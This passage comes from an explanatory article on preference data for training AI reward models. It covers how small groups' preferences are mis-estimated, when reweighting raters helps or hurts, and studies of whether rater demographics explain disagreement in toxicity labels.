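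This happens because the method learns each group's reward only from that group's labels. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a group with 1% of the labels has an error about 4.5 times as large as a group with 20%. Training then optimizes heavily for the worst-off group using an inaccurate estimate of what that group wants.

The 20% figure comes from one simple task with simulated preferences, so it isn't a general rule. Since the error depends on the number of labels, a share of 1% could be enough in a huge dataset if the labels came from many people.

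Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning features common to all groups from the whole dataset, and using each group's own labels only to estimate how much that group cares about each feature. In a similar task with film reviews, this raised a 1% minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, while a policy trained on the true rewards reached 0.81. On mathematics problems, it raised a 5% minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29. But the original method scored higher on the mathematics task when the minority's share was 15% (0.32 against 0.28) or 20% (0.30 against 0.27). Learning features from the whole dataset seems to help a group with little data, but to lower its score once it has enough data of its own.

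### People who are missing from every group

Weighting makes one crucial assumption. Within each group, the people in the sample must give the same answers, on average, as the people outside it. Otherwise, the error that remains is

sum over groups of (population share) × (average answer of sampled members − average answer of all members)

Suppose again that 58% of all people without a degree prefer A, but only 50% of those who join the rater pool do, perhaps because they spend more time online and have become used to gentler advice. Graduates in the pool answer like graduates in general. The unweighted share for A is now 41.6% and the weighted share is 46.4%. Weighting has roughly halved the error, but the developer would still choose B even though 52% of the population prefer A.

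Weighting can also make an error worse. If 72% of the non-graduates in the pool preferred A, the unweighted share would be 48.2%, because the shortage of non-graduates would partly offset their unusual opinions. Weighting would raise the share to 61.8%, more than twice as far from the true figure. In terms of Meng's identity, weighting helps only if it weakens the link between taking part and the answer, and weights for education don't always do that.

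How serious this is depends on how well recorded attributes predict people's answers, and they mostly predict them poorly. Raj tested whether six traits, including age, education and political orientation, explained differences in how PRISM participants used the scale. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

That would leave little for weights to correct. If offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and men and women are equally common, 1.8% of the variation corresponds to a difference of 2.7 points between the sexes. A pool with 80% men would be off by 0.8 points, which weighting by gender would remove. If the pool also attracted unusually generous raters of both sexes, gender weights would not correct the resulting error.

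In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) looked for such effects in ratings of harmful language. They used a statistical model with a separate baseline for every rater and every comment, and tested rater characteristics, text features, and combinations of the two. In two of the datasets, one with 262 raters and one with 1,385, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself. Most of the reliable effects came from text features, such as the number of hateful words.

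An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset found differences between demographic groups, but it didn't give each rater a baseline. Without one, 50 ratings from one harsh 60-year-old count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about 60-year-olds. The newer model avoids this mistake, but it is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so its results can't rule out modest differences between groups.

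Some characteristics did matter in combination with the text. In the smaller dataset, hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's. Weighting to correct the age mix could therefore improve the labels on comments containing such words, even if it barely changed the average over all comments. A developer can't judge the value of weights from overall averages alone.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) study polarization, meaning ratings that cluster around two or more separate values. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the two comments can hide that gender explains both disagreements. They developed a measure that analyzes each comment separately, and found that gender and race consistently explained some of the polarization in four datasets. So attributes can help explain disagreement on particular items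 even when they predict overall ratings poorly.

They also searched each comment's raters for a group of at least three whose ratings were not polarized. In two of the datasets, some comments had no such group, so no grouping of their raters by traits, recorded or unrecorded, could explain the disagreement. The researchers suspect that the relevant groups were missing from the few people who rated those comments.

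The small number of ratings may be enough to explain this, since those two datasets have only five or six per comment. If five people give scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, every group of three or more contains a gap, so every group counts as polarized. The other two datasets have at least 70 ratings per comment, so for any comment at least three raters must give the same score, and those three count as a group without polarization. The contrast between the datasets is therefore weak evidence of hidden groups. It does show that a handful of ratings per item is too few to identify which groups disagree, and the researchers estimate that reliable results need up to 20 raters per comment.

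Eckman and colleagues recommend weighting by attributes that influence both who takes part and how people answer. For an assistant's tone, whether someone likes direct advice would probably be a more useful attribute than age. No census records this, so the developer would have to ask a random sample of the population. If 60% of the raters but only 40% of the random sample said they liked directness, the weights would be 0.67 for raters who like it and 1.5 for the rest. By Kish's formula, the 1,000 weighted raters would still give estimates about as precise as those from 857 unweighted raters.
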